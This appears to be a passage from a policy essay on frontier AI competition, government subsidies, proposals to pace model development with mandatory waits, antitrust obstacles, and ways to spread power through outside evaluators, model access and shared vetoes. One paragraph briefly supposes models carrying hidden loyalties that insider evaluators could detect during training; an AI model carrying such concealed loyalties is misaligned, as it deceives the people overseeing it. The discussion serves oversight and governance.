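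The largest benefit comes from having three frontier developers instead of one, and there are already at least three. The more realistic danger is losing that benefit, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than everyone else. Adding a sixth developer far behind the leaders would do little to prevent this. Keeping the third and fourth developers close to the leaders would do more, but those are currently Google and Meta, which don't need subsidies.

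### Public money and the calls for a slower pace

Governments are subsidising chips and training while some of the leading developers are asking for help to slow down. Signatories of the July letter wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included staff of venture-backed companies such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*), so the idea has some support among entrants too.

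In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress. Amodei hoped this would give safety research an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His November essay proposes legislation, including a wait before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

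Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports. It may lengthen its wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to become extremely powerful. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei hoped for, but only if each wait delays the next model by its full length.

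Subsidies that reach the leading developers counteract waits like Anthropic's. If the leaders' effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, 10% more chips bring any given capability forward by about 13 days, which nearly cancels one of those waits. This speedup happens once, while a wait applies to every new frontier model. Fab subsidies are the most likely to cause it, though only after years of construction. Money or compute for a developer far behind the leaders hardly advances the frontier.

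An entrant close behind the leaders, however, gives them more to lose by waiting. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by three to four months. A leader could wait 60 to 90 days once and keep its position, but probably not twice, unless its followers also waited. Anthropic's founders wanted the company to reduce the risks of AI across the industry, yet Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

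Governments could ease the conflict by attaching pacing rules to their support. A developer that wanted months on a public supercomputer would have to accept the same waits and inspections as the leaders. Belfield suggests placing similar conditions on access to advanced chips in general. Such conditions would not bind developers that don't need the government's chips, including Chinese developers.

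Some critics suspect that pacing is a way to protect the incumbents. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports their concern that a slowdown could consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to catch up. The effect depends on the rule. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier gives followers time to close the gap, while a limit on everyone's compute growth would preserve the current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself, least of all under the company that is winning.

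Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem in his September essay and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least permit them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws want developers to work together on safety, according to a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). A law that set the same waiting period for every developer would let the companies slow down without a private agreement.

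### Spreading power without adding developers

Outside testing provides some of the scrutiny that competitors would, without another company racing to the frontier. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Evaluators inside a company could look for hidden loyalties in a model during training, which outsiders can't see. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away, so the law needs to require access. Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find.

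The testers also need compute, which is cheap by frontier standards. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $22 million, roughly half of 1% of the $4 billion a year for one extra frontier developer. If the money goes to safety research, it also makes a slower pace of development more useful. A government that funds this research should still keep the findings from people who would use them to build more capable models, though this is not always possible because the same discovery can improve both safety and capability.

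Wide access to finished models addresses a different part of the coup argument, the fear that a few people will have capabilities nobody else can use. Forethought suggests making a leading developer sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. Because the models stay on the developer's own servers, it can keep its safeguards in place, but it can also cut customers off. Competitors can also use the models' answers to train their own models.

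Forethought's stronger proposal would make the leading developer sell others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, such models would be about ten months behind the leader's best, and well behind the best open-weight models available today. The rule would therefore change little now, but it would start to matter if one developer pulled far ahead. There would then also be more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

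Governments could also share in the decisions, through board seats, a veto such as the golden share in US Steel, or votes for several countries. Belfield describes a technical version in which chips start a frontier training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each party would then have a veto that company managers could not simply ignore. But any one party could block all the others, and chipmakers still have to develop the necessary hardware and build it into new chips.
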